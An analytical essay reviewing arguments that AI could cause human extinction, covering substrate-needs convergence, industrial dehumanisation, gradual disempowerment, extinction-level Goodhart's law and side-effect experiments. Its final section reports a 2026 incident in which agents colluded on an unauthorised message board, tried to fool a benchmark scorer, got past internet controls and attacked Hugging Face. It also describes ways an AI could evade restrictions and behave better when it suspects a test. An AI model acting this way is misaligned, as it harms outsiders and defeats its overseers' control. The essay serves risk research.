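Kate Vredenburgh suggested in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that competition with AIs might leave people alive but with unacceptably poor lives. Cappelen and colleagues doubted that competition for resources would push people down to subsistence but no further. An AI that valued human survival slightly and human comfort not at all could still produce the outcome Vredenburgh described, because it would give people just enough to live on and take everything else.

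Dung argues that the four routes leave out a world with many powerful AIs, in which people survive because the AIs keep one another in check. If Cappelen and colleagues have missed ways to survive, their method gives an upper bound on the risk. The usual method adds up the ways AI might destroy humanity and may miss some, so it gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have missed much.

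Cappelen and colleagues do consider many AIs as a fifth route to survival. In their simple model, if there is only one superintelligent AI, people survive if it is aligned. If there are many, some will be aligned and others not, and if they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones will get a share of the resources and can use it to look after people. Even a tiny share could be enough, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. But Cappelen and colleagues warn that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, that it might be easy for misaligned AIs to destroy humanity despite the aligned ones, and that the effort of keeping an AI aligned might leave it weaker than its rivals.

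## The same argument without a single AI that has goals

If looking after people makes an AI weaker than its rivals, what happens to the Earth may depend less on any AI's goals than on which AIs spread. Premises 3 and 4 describe what an unstoppable AI would pursue and why its goals would not protect people. The argument could replace both premises with selection among machines, or with competition among firms and states. Machines could still push the Earth out of the narrow range of physical conditions that people need, without any system choosing that outcome.

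### How selection could replace a goal

Selection requires that variants differ, that their differences last from copy to copy, and that those differences affect how fast each variant spreads. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* notes that Dan Hendrycks used these conditions to argue that evolution would make AI agents selfish. The conditions apply to factories too. If a few automated refineries use a cheaper process that releases a poisonous gas, they have more money to reinvest, so their share of the industry grows even if none of their owners wants to release the gas.

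How fast this happens depends on how much care slows growth. If careless machinery grows at a rate g, and careful machinery, which gives up some growth to keep the Earth livable, grows at g − c, the ratio of careless to careful machinery grows in proportion to e^(ct). Suppose one part in a million is careless at first and doubles every year. If care slows growth by 1%, the careless part needs about 2,000 years to catch up, so selection hardly matters. But careful machinery has to stop expanding on Earth at some point, or it will overheat the planet itself. From then on, the careless part needs only about 20 years to catch up, because twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

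This assumes that nobody intervenes. If the careful majority finds and dismantles more than half of the careless machinery each year, the careless part shrinks instead.

### Substrate-needs convergence

Selection might also act on the parts of a single AI. According to the theory of substrate-needs convergence, machinery that can maintain itself without people will evolve to create surroundings that suit its substrate, the material it is made of, and those surroundings will kill us. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, developed the theory, and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen has defended it in many online discussions. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped edit, sets out the theory in nine steps, paraphrased below in plainer words.

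1. No system, however intelligent, can fully observe, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it did not foresee.
3. Some of these effects will make some of its parts favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection will favour those parts over parts that stick to the AI's original goals.
5. Resisting this selection would take more control than any system can have.
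6. The parts that best serve their own needs will gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines will outcompete living things.
9. The AI will therefore eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever goals it had at first.

Chips, motors and sensors wear out, so a self-sufficient AI has to keep making new ones, and parts that cause more of their own kind to be made become more common. For example, a controller in a chip factory might learn a furnace setting that makes chips last longer. More of the next generation of machines would contain chips from that factory, and the setting would spread with them, even if it also released more of a toxic gas that nobody was measuring. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* defines the "code" that evolves as every stable arrangement in the hardware as well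 as the software, so even one centrally run AI counts as a population under that definition.

Yudkowsky argued that evolution is slow, calculating that a gene that gives its bearers 3% more offspring takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* objects that he considered only random mutations passed from parent to child, whereas machines can learn new code and copy it directly to other machines. Landry estimates that machine evolution would destroy ecosystems within 500 years. Fast copying answers Yudkowsky's calculation well, but it also helps the argument's critics, because an AI that can spread a harmful change in seconds can spread a repair just as quickly.

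Step 7 is weaker than it looks. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supports it by citing the deadly heat and chemicals of chip-making, but a factory can contain those. The main danger is growth. Steps 3 to 6 already predict growth, so the conclusion could hold without step 7, but only if growth on Earth continued until the planet was no longer fit for humans.

### Whether control could keep up

Most of the debate is about step 5. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader accepted that small errors are almost inevitable but denied that they have to build up until the system fails. Engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates and can spend extra on backups, and a superintelligence should be better at this.

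Simple redundancy can be very effective. Suppose five copies of a program vote on each decision, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted. The chance that a majority is corrupted at once is about 1 in 100 million. With seven copies, it falls to about 1 in 30 billion.

Defenders of the theory agree that such methods work for stored bits and for aircraft whose software seldom changes. They doubt that the methods work for machinery that keeps learning, where errors are much harder to define. Five copies with the same flaw will all miss the same mistake. Checks also remove only the faults they can detect, so the others can spread.

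One defender gave the example of a Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight despite the company's procedures and government oversight. The example does show that small oversights can combine into a serious failure, but the plane landed, nobody died, and regulators grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them. Step 5 requires failures that nobody can correct in time, and this one led to a correction within days.

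*Lenses of Control*, a follow-up essay, argues that controlling AI should be compared to controlling what jet travel does to society, not to preventing crashes. Engineers have mostly succeeded at preventing crashes, but they have made much less effort to control the social effects, which in turn influence what kinds of aircraft they build next. The plough increased harvests, but it also contributed to social hierarchy and large-scale war. An AI that shaped the whole world would have to model all such effects, including its own. People face the same problem, but they depend on the living world, so damage to it eventually gives them a reason to stop, which machines would not have.

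This is the strongest part of the case, because it explains why an AI might neglect damage that humans would have to deal with. But an AI that cared about people would have a reason to look for such damage, and it could find it without predicting every effect of a factory. It could measure the air and close the factory if the air got worse, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. For step 5 to be true, corrections like this would have to keep missing something deadly or come too late, which is a much stronger claim than that prediction is imperfect.

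An AI that discovered it was bound to drift might shut itself down. A commenter compared such an AI to a kind villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon. Another participant answered that an AI that found it couldn't protect people might stop caring about them and pursue its other goals. But then the danger would come from the AI's goals, as in premise 4.

Machines could also avoid conflict with living things by changing what they are made of or where they are. When a critic suggested that an AI could move to biological hardware, a defender replied that an AI made entirely of material like ours would no longer be artificial in the relevant sense. In another discussion, a defender accepted that the theory would apply little, if at all, to bioengineered workers.

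The other option is to leave the Earth. A commenter on *The Control Problem*, an earlier presentation of the theory, took it to be claiming that safe AI is logically impossible, and pointed out that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Defenders replied that with enough machines in space, some would eventually return to Earth. The commenter thought arguments like this could show at most that safe AI is impossible in practice. If the other machines can guard the Earth against the few that return, the arguments do not show even that.

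### Which claims have a proof

Rice's theorem sets one mathematical limit on control: no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider reviews logical, mathematical and computational limits like this one and argues that complete control of a superintelligence is unattainable. She uses "complete control" to mean that people can fully predict what the AI does and that it always meets their safety requirements.

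Keeping people alive may take much less than complete control. Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but engineers can prove that particular programs behave as intended, especially programs designed to be easy to check. The theorem does not show how large an AI's uncontrolled effects would be, or whether they would make the Earth less habitable.

Step 5 is a claim about those effects, and its supporters had not proved it in a form others could readily check. Landry set out his reasoning in computer programs and a specialised analytical language. According to *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for mathematicians to join a project led by Ellen, nobody had yet proved the result in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises.

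The project was to begin with a simple model of "hashiness", the degree to which a function scrambles its input. Landry had worked out the model in conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg. If a function is very hashy, the only way to find out what it will do is to run it, so a controller cannot tell in advance whether the result will be safe. The project left the step from uncontrollable effects to extinction for later work. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, describes the theory as holding that safe AI of this kind is impossible in principle, but this remains an assertion.

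### Industrial dehumanisation

Machines might also displace people while still pursuing the goals their owners gave them. In 2024 Critch described how the gradual automation of industry could produce an economy that sustains itself without humans as workers or customers. Its growth could then kill people through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three. He calls this extinction by industrial dehumanisation.

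Critch thought the process would continue because some people would accept it. He uses "successionism" to mean accepting machines as a species that will replace humanity. He expected 1 to 10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it until they too died. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were willing to cause human extinction for the sake of other goals. Solving the technical problem of obedience would not prevent this kind of extinction, because these developers' AIs could obey them perfectly.

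Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance of extinction because people lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, and a further 50% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanisation. He thought extinction by the second route would most likely become inevitable between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

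These figures imply that if humanity survived the first danger, it would have a 77% (50/65) chance of dying from the second. That is very high for a process people could still stop in its early stages, and Critch did not derive it from a model.

Critch's dates would also be hard to meet. For waste heat to warm the planet by about 42 °C by 2050, world energy use would have to double roughly every two years, even ignoring the time the oceans take to warm. Poison or war could kill people sooner, but some would probably take shelter, and his dates leave little time for every shelter to fail.

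One commenter doubted that industrial dehumanisation would ever be the cause of extinction, because technology advanced enough to bring it about could probably also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that loss of control was the more likely cause if everyone died within about ten years, but his forecast covered a longer period.

Another commenter objected that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the difficulty would be agreeing that extinction was coming and what to do about it. The commenter added that AI could help with both, and that a slow decline would leave years to use that help. This seems a good reason to doubt the 77%, though people can agree about a danger and still each wait for someone else to prevent it.

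As a remedy, Critch proposes protecting industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture and education. Companies in these industries would make money by keeping people alive and would lobby for policies that help keep them alive. He chose to work in health technology partly for this reason.

Commenters asked how people could keep such protections without economic, political or military power, and Critch agreed that they could not. He wanted to sustain those industries while people still had influence as their customers. A different worry was that AI-run industries would take all the resources and leave nothing for healthcare. Someone else replied that what matters is whom an industry serves, not who runs it, since AI might run hospitals for human patients. But a hospital has to buy energy and materials in the same markets as machine industries, and having human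 customers will not protect it if those industries can pay more.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose those markets even if hardly anyone wanted that to happen. Krueger, who wrote the original fragility argument with Critch, is a co-author. The paper argues that economies and states serve people partly because they cannot run without them. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI replaced workers, most people would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

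At first, people might lose influence but stay rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and use "absolute disempowerment" for when people struggle to meet basic needs. That could happen in two main ways. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as total output rose. Or suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need, because serving machines paid better. Entertainment might still be cheap and plentiful, since it takes little land or material.

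Prices could quickly rise far beyond incomes. If a household spends a tenth of its income on food, and food prices double every year relative to that income, food will cost its entire income in a little over three years. People might see no warning of this in early figures. In a simplified simulation that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

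*Gradual Disempowerment* claims only that extinction is plausible, because people need substantial resources to live well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lays out the scenario as a series of steps in which AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic survival needs. Because it classifies the risk as unintentional and involving many agents, it places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI systems and whether people's needs are met, rather than in the systems themselves.

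Redistribution could break that chain. People could own shares in automated firms, or governments could tax the firms and pay everyone an income. The tax could be small, because after ten more doublings of energy use, growing everyone's food under electric lamps would take only 0.2 to 0.4% of that energy. But people would need enough political power to collect the tax, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that power.

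An income also would not protect people from the waste heat of so much industry, since a household cannot buy a cooler climate for itself alone. Even people who could afford food would need some way to limit the industry that paid them. The waste heat problem is where gradual disempowerment comes closest to the human fragility argument.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might struggle to stop the decline even if they noticed it, because companies made rich by automation would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This would make it harder to use one institution to correct another. The mechanism is believable, but they do not show that corporate influence would always outweigh pressure from voters, and a sharp rise in food prices is hard for any government to ignore.

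Another reply is that AI might not keep improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption of gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. If unemployment or political conflict stopped companies from building data centres and robots, society might break down before machines could run without people. That would be a disaster, but it would also interrupt the process that was expected to make human labour unnecessary.

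### Whether protective goals would be enough

The table compares the three versions with the original argument about a single AI.

| Version | Control | Speed | Competition | Would protective goals in individual systems be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single AI with goals | Nobody can stop the AI, but it controls its own actions | Any | None needed | Yes, if the goals last |
| Substrate-needs convergence | Not even the AI can fully control its own parts | Under 500 years, by Landry's estimate | Among parts of the machinery | No, if step 5 is true |
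| Industrial dehumanisation | People can direct AIs, but some use them to build an economy without humans | Last deaths in 2040–2050, by Critch's estimate | Between industries that serve people and industries that serve machines | Not if the AIs simply obey their owners |
| Gradual disempowerment | People gradually lose influence over markets and states | No date given | Among firms, states and cultures | Not if the AIs only follow their designers' intentions |

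The last two answers depend on what counts as a protective goal. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they are right about that kind of alignment. An AI that faithfully serves a mining company may outbid a farmer for land because the company wants it. An AI that refused to help make the Earth unsurvivable, whoever gave the order, would be a much better safeguard. If every powerful AI refused, people might still become poor and lose their influence, but it would be hard for machine industry to kill them all.

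A shared refusal would also reduce competitive pressure, because no firm could gain by using a less careful AI. But each AI would have to recognise when its small contribution added to a deadly total. One more power station barely affects the climate, and an AI that judged each station separately might approve all of them. The AIs would need a common limit on heat, poisons and land use, and some way to divide it among their owners.

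The careful AIs would also have to enforce the limit against any careless industry that kept growing after the others had stopped. They would have most of the machines at first, so they could probably shut that industry down if they found it early and their owners let them.

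## How the argument could be tested

Nobody yet knows whether powerful AIs would enforce such a limit on one another. The most direct test would be to deploy a prepotent AI and observe the result, but nobody should do that. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) considered whether theory could replace that experiment, and worked out what a model would have to contain to be informative.

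### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's law is the idea, from economics, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that cares only about exam results, for example, may teach little except how to pass exams. Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is the hypothesis that almost any goal people might give an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it "to the extreme". Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

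The words "to the extreme" limit the law to an AI that can optimise without limit, and leave open whether any real AI could come close to that. A quantitative version would have to state how much optimisation is enough to cause extinction, and how that amount depends on the goal. The human fragility argument needs something like the quantitative version, because a prepotent AI is very powerful but not unlimited. If extinction followed only after an AI had used most of the energy in the galaxy, the law could be true and premise 3 could still be false. Refuting the law would tell us more than confirming it, because if many goals left people alive however hard an AI pursued them, premise 3 would lose much of its support.

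Kovarik and colleagues give an argument for the law that they consider representative of the literature. It has four steps.

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with an imperfect goal and no restrictions has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
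3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The AI might also kill people early on to stop them from objecting.
4. Restrictions would fail against a sufficiently powerful AI. It could act through people and organisations, build tools or copies of itself, disable the restrictions, or do something that nobody had foreseen.

To illustrate the fourth step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade someone outside to carry out its plans, build a second robot that the order doesn't cover, or damage its own cameras so that it can't see the line.

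The first step requires more than the human fragility argument does, since people could survive under an AI with a fairly poor grasp of their values. Human fragility becomes relevant at the third step.

### What a model would have to include

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model must include the Moon's motion to settle their disagreement, but it might not need to be accurate in other ways. Similarly, each step of the argument for extinction contains something that a model must be able to represent. They add two general conditions, the last two in the table.

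| Condition | A model that fails it |
| --- | --- |
| Concepts that matter to people, such as harm, are not basic parts of the model | An agent chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual meeting space full of objects that do nothing |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which a crash might kill the captain but not humanity |
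| The agent has at least one way around restrictions | A model of the Earth inside the computer game Minecraft |
| The designers were at least trying to represent reality | Chess, as a model of a war between medieval kingdoms |
| Experts can find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal | The real world |

A model can meet the fourth condition in any of four ways. It can contain other agents that react flexibly, unlike the characters in the life-simulation game The Sims. It can let the agent copy itself, unlike a version of Core War (a game between competing computer programs) that forbids copying. It can make its restrictions part of the world that the agent can change. Many thought experiments fail here because they treat the AI's goal as if it were written down outside the universe. Finally, it can contain possibilities that its designers did not know about, though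 designers rule this out if they treat every use of a bug as cheating.

The last condition in the table differs from the others because a model that fails it can still be useful for experiments, though nobody can use such a model to prove anything about the best strategies.

Most of the existing mathematics does not meet these conditions. For example, the model behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete goals takes the things people value as given and has no outcome that represents extinction.

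### Why the risk may be invisible

Each condition seems to make a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met them all would be too complex to prove much about. They do not show this, but even simple rules can produce systems that are hard to analyse. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Some patterns in it can copy themselves, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary pattern will eventually do.

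Experiments avoid the need for proofs, but more informative experiments may require more powerful AI, and building it increases the risk if the risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect a risk of extinction from AI. They expect the same difficulty with harms that many AI systems cause together, such as the gradual loss of human influence.

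Invisibility doesn't help either side. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns that nobody has demonstrated the danger should multiply the odds they gave it by

Pr(no demonstration | danger is real) / Pr(no demonstration | danger is not real).

If researchers would probably fail to demonstrate it in either case, this ratio is close to 1, so someone who began with a 10% chance of danger should still put it at about 10%. Neither the lack of proof nor the difficulty of getting it is a reason to become more or less worried.

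Researchers can study a danger even when it is too risky to test directly. Nobody should cause a large asteroid impact to test its effects, but astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can study old craters. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question about AI into smaller ones that researchers could answer using simpler models. Some evidence already exists about what happens to other species when a much more powerful one remakes the Earth, and about whether AI systems respect things their goals leave out.

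### What humans have done to other species

Humans are the closest thing in nature to a prepotent AI. They have changed the whole Earth, no other species can stop them, and they seldom think about other species when they drain a marsh or build a port. If the human fragility argument is right about the danger of indifferent power, human activity should have wiped out many species as a side effect.

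The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, a catalogue of species and their risk of extinction. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026) reports that the IUCN's July 2026 update counted 951 extinct species among the 175,909 it had assessed. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted extinct genera, which are groups of closely related species. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* goes back 126,000 years, and *High levels of species' extirpation in an urban environment* covers native species that have disappeared from Berlin but may survive elsewhere. The mammal percentages below are calculated from the counts.

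| Group | Losses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All assessed species since 1500 | 951 of 175,909 | 0.5% |
| All assessed genera since 1500 | 102 of 22,760 | 0.45% |
| Mammal species since 1500 | 80 of about 5,800 | 1.4% |
| Mammal species in the past 126,000 years | At least 351 of about 6,050 | 5.8% |
| Native species of Berlin | 1,433 of 9,052 | 16% |

The first two rows probably miss many extinctions. According to Butler Nature (2025), the IUCN has formally assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals. The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* says the true losses of invertebrates and plants are certainly far higher than the recorded ones. But a higher total doesn't necessarily mean that a higher share of species has been lost. Wiens and Saban found no sign that the share of genera lost differs between thinly assessed and well-assessed groups of animals,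 and they think the IUCN has tended to select extinct insects for assessment. Even if the true share of species lost were ten times the recorded one, about 95% of species would still exist.

Some entries on the Red List are clear examples of extinction as a side effect of human activity that wasn't meant to harm the species. *2026*, a review of the July update on Artensterben, a German website about extinct species, describes a snail that lived only in Lake Pețea in Romania. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014, and the last snail in captivity died in 2016. Another snail, which lived at a single site near Barcelona, probably disappeared because of the growth of the port and construction for the 1992 Olympics.

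Other extinctions fit the argument less well. Humans caused nearly all bird extinctions since 1500, directly or indirectly. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* found no bird species, and only one subspecies, that had died out because of a natural catastrophe. The main causes were invasive species, habitat loss (mostly from farming) and overexploitation. Hunters want the birds they kill, so hunting a bird to extinction is not a side effect of ignoring it. The causes also often act together, which makes it difficult to attribute a separate percentage of extinctions to habitat loss. In Hawaii, foraging pigs changed the habitat in ways that helped mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carried malaria to the birds.

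The importance of habitat loss depends on the place. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes another study, by Saban and Wiens, of 912 extinct species. Invasive species were the most common cause on islands, where most of the extinctions happened, while habitat loss was the most important cause on continents. Most of the species now at risk live on the mainland and face habitat destruction, so the record so far may understate what habitat loss will do. According to Artensterben, 49,505 of the assessed species, or 28%, are at risk of extinction.

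A critic of the human fragility argument can reply that more than 99% of assessed species have survived five centuries in which humans cleared forests, dammed rivers and built cities with little thought for most of them. In Berlin, 59% of native species are not threatened, and none of the species the city has lost is extinct worldwide. This is good evidence that a power can transform a place without caring about its inhabitants and leave most of them alive. But Berlin's lost species survive because they also live elsewhere, and humans would have nowhere else to live if an AI treated the whole Earth as people have treated Berlin.

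### Why the comparison is limited

The biggest problem with the comparison is that humans need much the same air and temperature as other animals. When people limit air pollution or global warming for their own sake, they also protect millions of other species, whether or not they care about them. An AI that needed neither oxygen nor a mild climate would not have this reason to limit either. The survival of most species under human rule is therefore weak evidence about what machines would do to the air or the climate. It is better evidence about what they would do with land, which humans do take from other species.

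We can check this explanation by looking at species that share few of our needs. Artensterben reports on the first full assessment of molluscs found only at hydrothermal vents. Of 201 species, 62% are at risk of extinction, mainly from plans for deep-sea mining. That is more than twice the share for all assessed species. People can mine a vent without making their own surroundings any worse, so self-interest does little to protect the molluscs. However, these species also live in very small areas, which would put them at risk anyway, and the figure is a judgement about future mining rather than a count of losses. More than 30 other deep-sea species are not at risk, because they live where mining is illegal.

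That last group benefits from deliberate protection, as do many species on land. Only about 300 numbats, small Australian marsupials, were left by the end of the 1970s. Conservationists bred them in captivity and controlled the cats and foxes that ate them. There are now between 2,000 and 3,000, but they occupy only about 0.04% of their former range. An indifferent AI would make no such effort to protect humans.

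Humans also differ from most extinct genera in ways that favour the critics. Wiens and Saban found that 76% of the extinct genera had lived only on islands, and most contained a single species. Humans live on every continent, eat almost anything and can plan ahead, so they are much harder to wipe out than a snail species confined to one lake. But the choice of comparison again matters a great deal. Of all assessed species, 0.5% have been lost, compared with nearly 6% of mammal species over 126,000 years, and every other species of great ape is now endangered or critically endangered.

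Humanity's impact on the Earth may also be too small to be a fair test. Waste heat would become a danger only after about nine more doublings of energy use. Wiens and Saban dispute Ceballos and Ehrlich's claim that the loss of genera is "destroying the conditions that make human life possible". They argue that losing a genus on one island would presumably have little effect on ecosystems worldwide. If they are right, humans have not come close to making the Earth unlivable by driving genera extinct, and we can't tell from the record what a far larger industry would do.

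### Side effects in simulated worlds

Researchers can test directly whether an AI system protects things that its goal leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that harmful side effects would tend to multiply in complex environments. It proposed an experiment in which an agent has to move a block across a room full of vases. Nobody tells the agent to avoid the vases, and the room changes every time so that the agent can't memorise a safe path.

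*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) put a similar idea into practice in a world based on Conway's Game of Life. Agents earned rewards for creating or removing certain patterns of cells, and could easily disturb other patterns that the rewards did not cover. After training with a standard reinforcement learning method, the agents did their tasks well on benchmark levels but tended to cause large side effects. This supports the claim that ordinary reward training gives an agent no reason to protect what the reward omits. It doesn't show that the damage would grow until nothing was left, and SafeLife has no outcome that represents human extinction.

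*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks (2020)* shows why an obvious remedy, rewarding an agent for keeping its actions reversible, can fail. An agent that has to make an omelette must break some eggs, which it cannot undo. Once it has lost the reward for reversibility, it has no reason to avoid breaking a vase too.

The paper's method rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks that people might give it later. Suppose that an agent loses 0.05 points by walking around a vase, and that one in 20 possible future tasks needs the vase. If the agent earns b points for being able to do all of the future tasks, it loses b/20 points by breaking the vase, so it walks around the vase only if b is more than 1. If only one task in 200 needs the vase, b has to be more than 10. The method therefore depends on the list of future tasks, and an agent would protect breathable air only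 if enough of those tasks required it.

The simplest form of this reward creates another problem because it can give an agent a reason to interfere with other people. The agent might, for example, stop them from eating the food in a kitchen so that the food remains available for later tasks. The corrected method compares the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In small grid worlds, it avoided both side effects and interference.

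*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments (2020)* tested a related penalty in SafeLife's larger worlds. The agent lost points for changing its ability to pursue an unrelated, randomly generated goal. One such goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with only a modest loss of performance. The paper still warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. Because a penalty may make a system worse at its main job, developers may be tempted to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of competitors.

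These agents had no information about what vases are or why people want them. A modern language model has learned such things from its training data, so an experiment with one could test the argument more directly. Researchers could put a model in charge of a simulated economy whose residents need clean air and farmland, leave the residents out of its instructions, and vary how much output it would lose by keeping them alive. If the model protected them when this reduced output by 1% but not by 10%, that would give a rough estimate of how much output it would give up to spare them. In some runs, the residents could appear only indirectly, in food sales or hospital records, to test whether the model looked for people nobody had mentioned. A model might still behave better in the simulation than outside it, since some models behave better when they identify a situation as a likely test.

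### Agents that ignored their limits in 2026

Some of the best evidence about recent models comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because nobody could break in that way.

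OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up and used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the same general picture. The company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

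The agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark scored their work. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented this check, and that the agents could simply have submitted their answers. Bostrom's fictional paperclip maker behaves in the same way when it keeps building equipment to check its count. The agents' tasks had a definite end, but the agents still did far more than the tasks required because they were unsure whether they had succeeded.

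METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined quickly. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

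The break-in is stronger evidence than the SafeLife results that an AI may ignore limits, because these agents understood the limits. It also fits the claim that an AI can harm outsiders while pursuing a narrow goal, without wishing to hurt them. But the agents attacked Hugging Face deliberately, as a means to an end, so the case is better evidence for harmful instrumental goals than for unintended side effects.

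The incident may not generalise, partly because the agents' job was to hack, many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR studied only the agents that used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Its investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

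However, according to METR, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, about two months before the July attack. Investigators have found similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. If people took two months to respond, they could lose control of an industry that doubled every week, but probably not of one that doubled every year.

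None of this shows that AI has the physical power that premise 2 requires. The agents broke into computers, but they did not take over power stations, robots or factories, and they depended on chips and electricity that people supplied. Although the agents were hard to supervise, people could still stop them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved.

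Evidence about physical power would have to come from industry. Engineers could measure what share of its own parts an automated factory can make, and how long a power station or chip plant can run without staff. Governments could hold drills to find out how quickly they can shut down data centres. These tests would not require building a more powerful AI, and they could show, while there was still time to respond, whether people were losing the ability to stop one.
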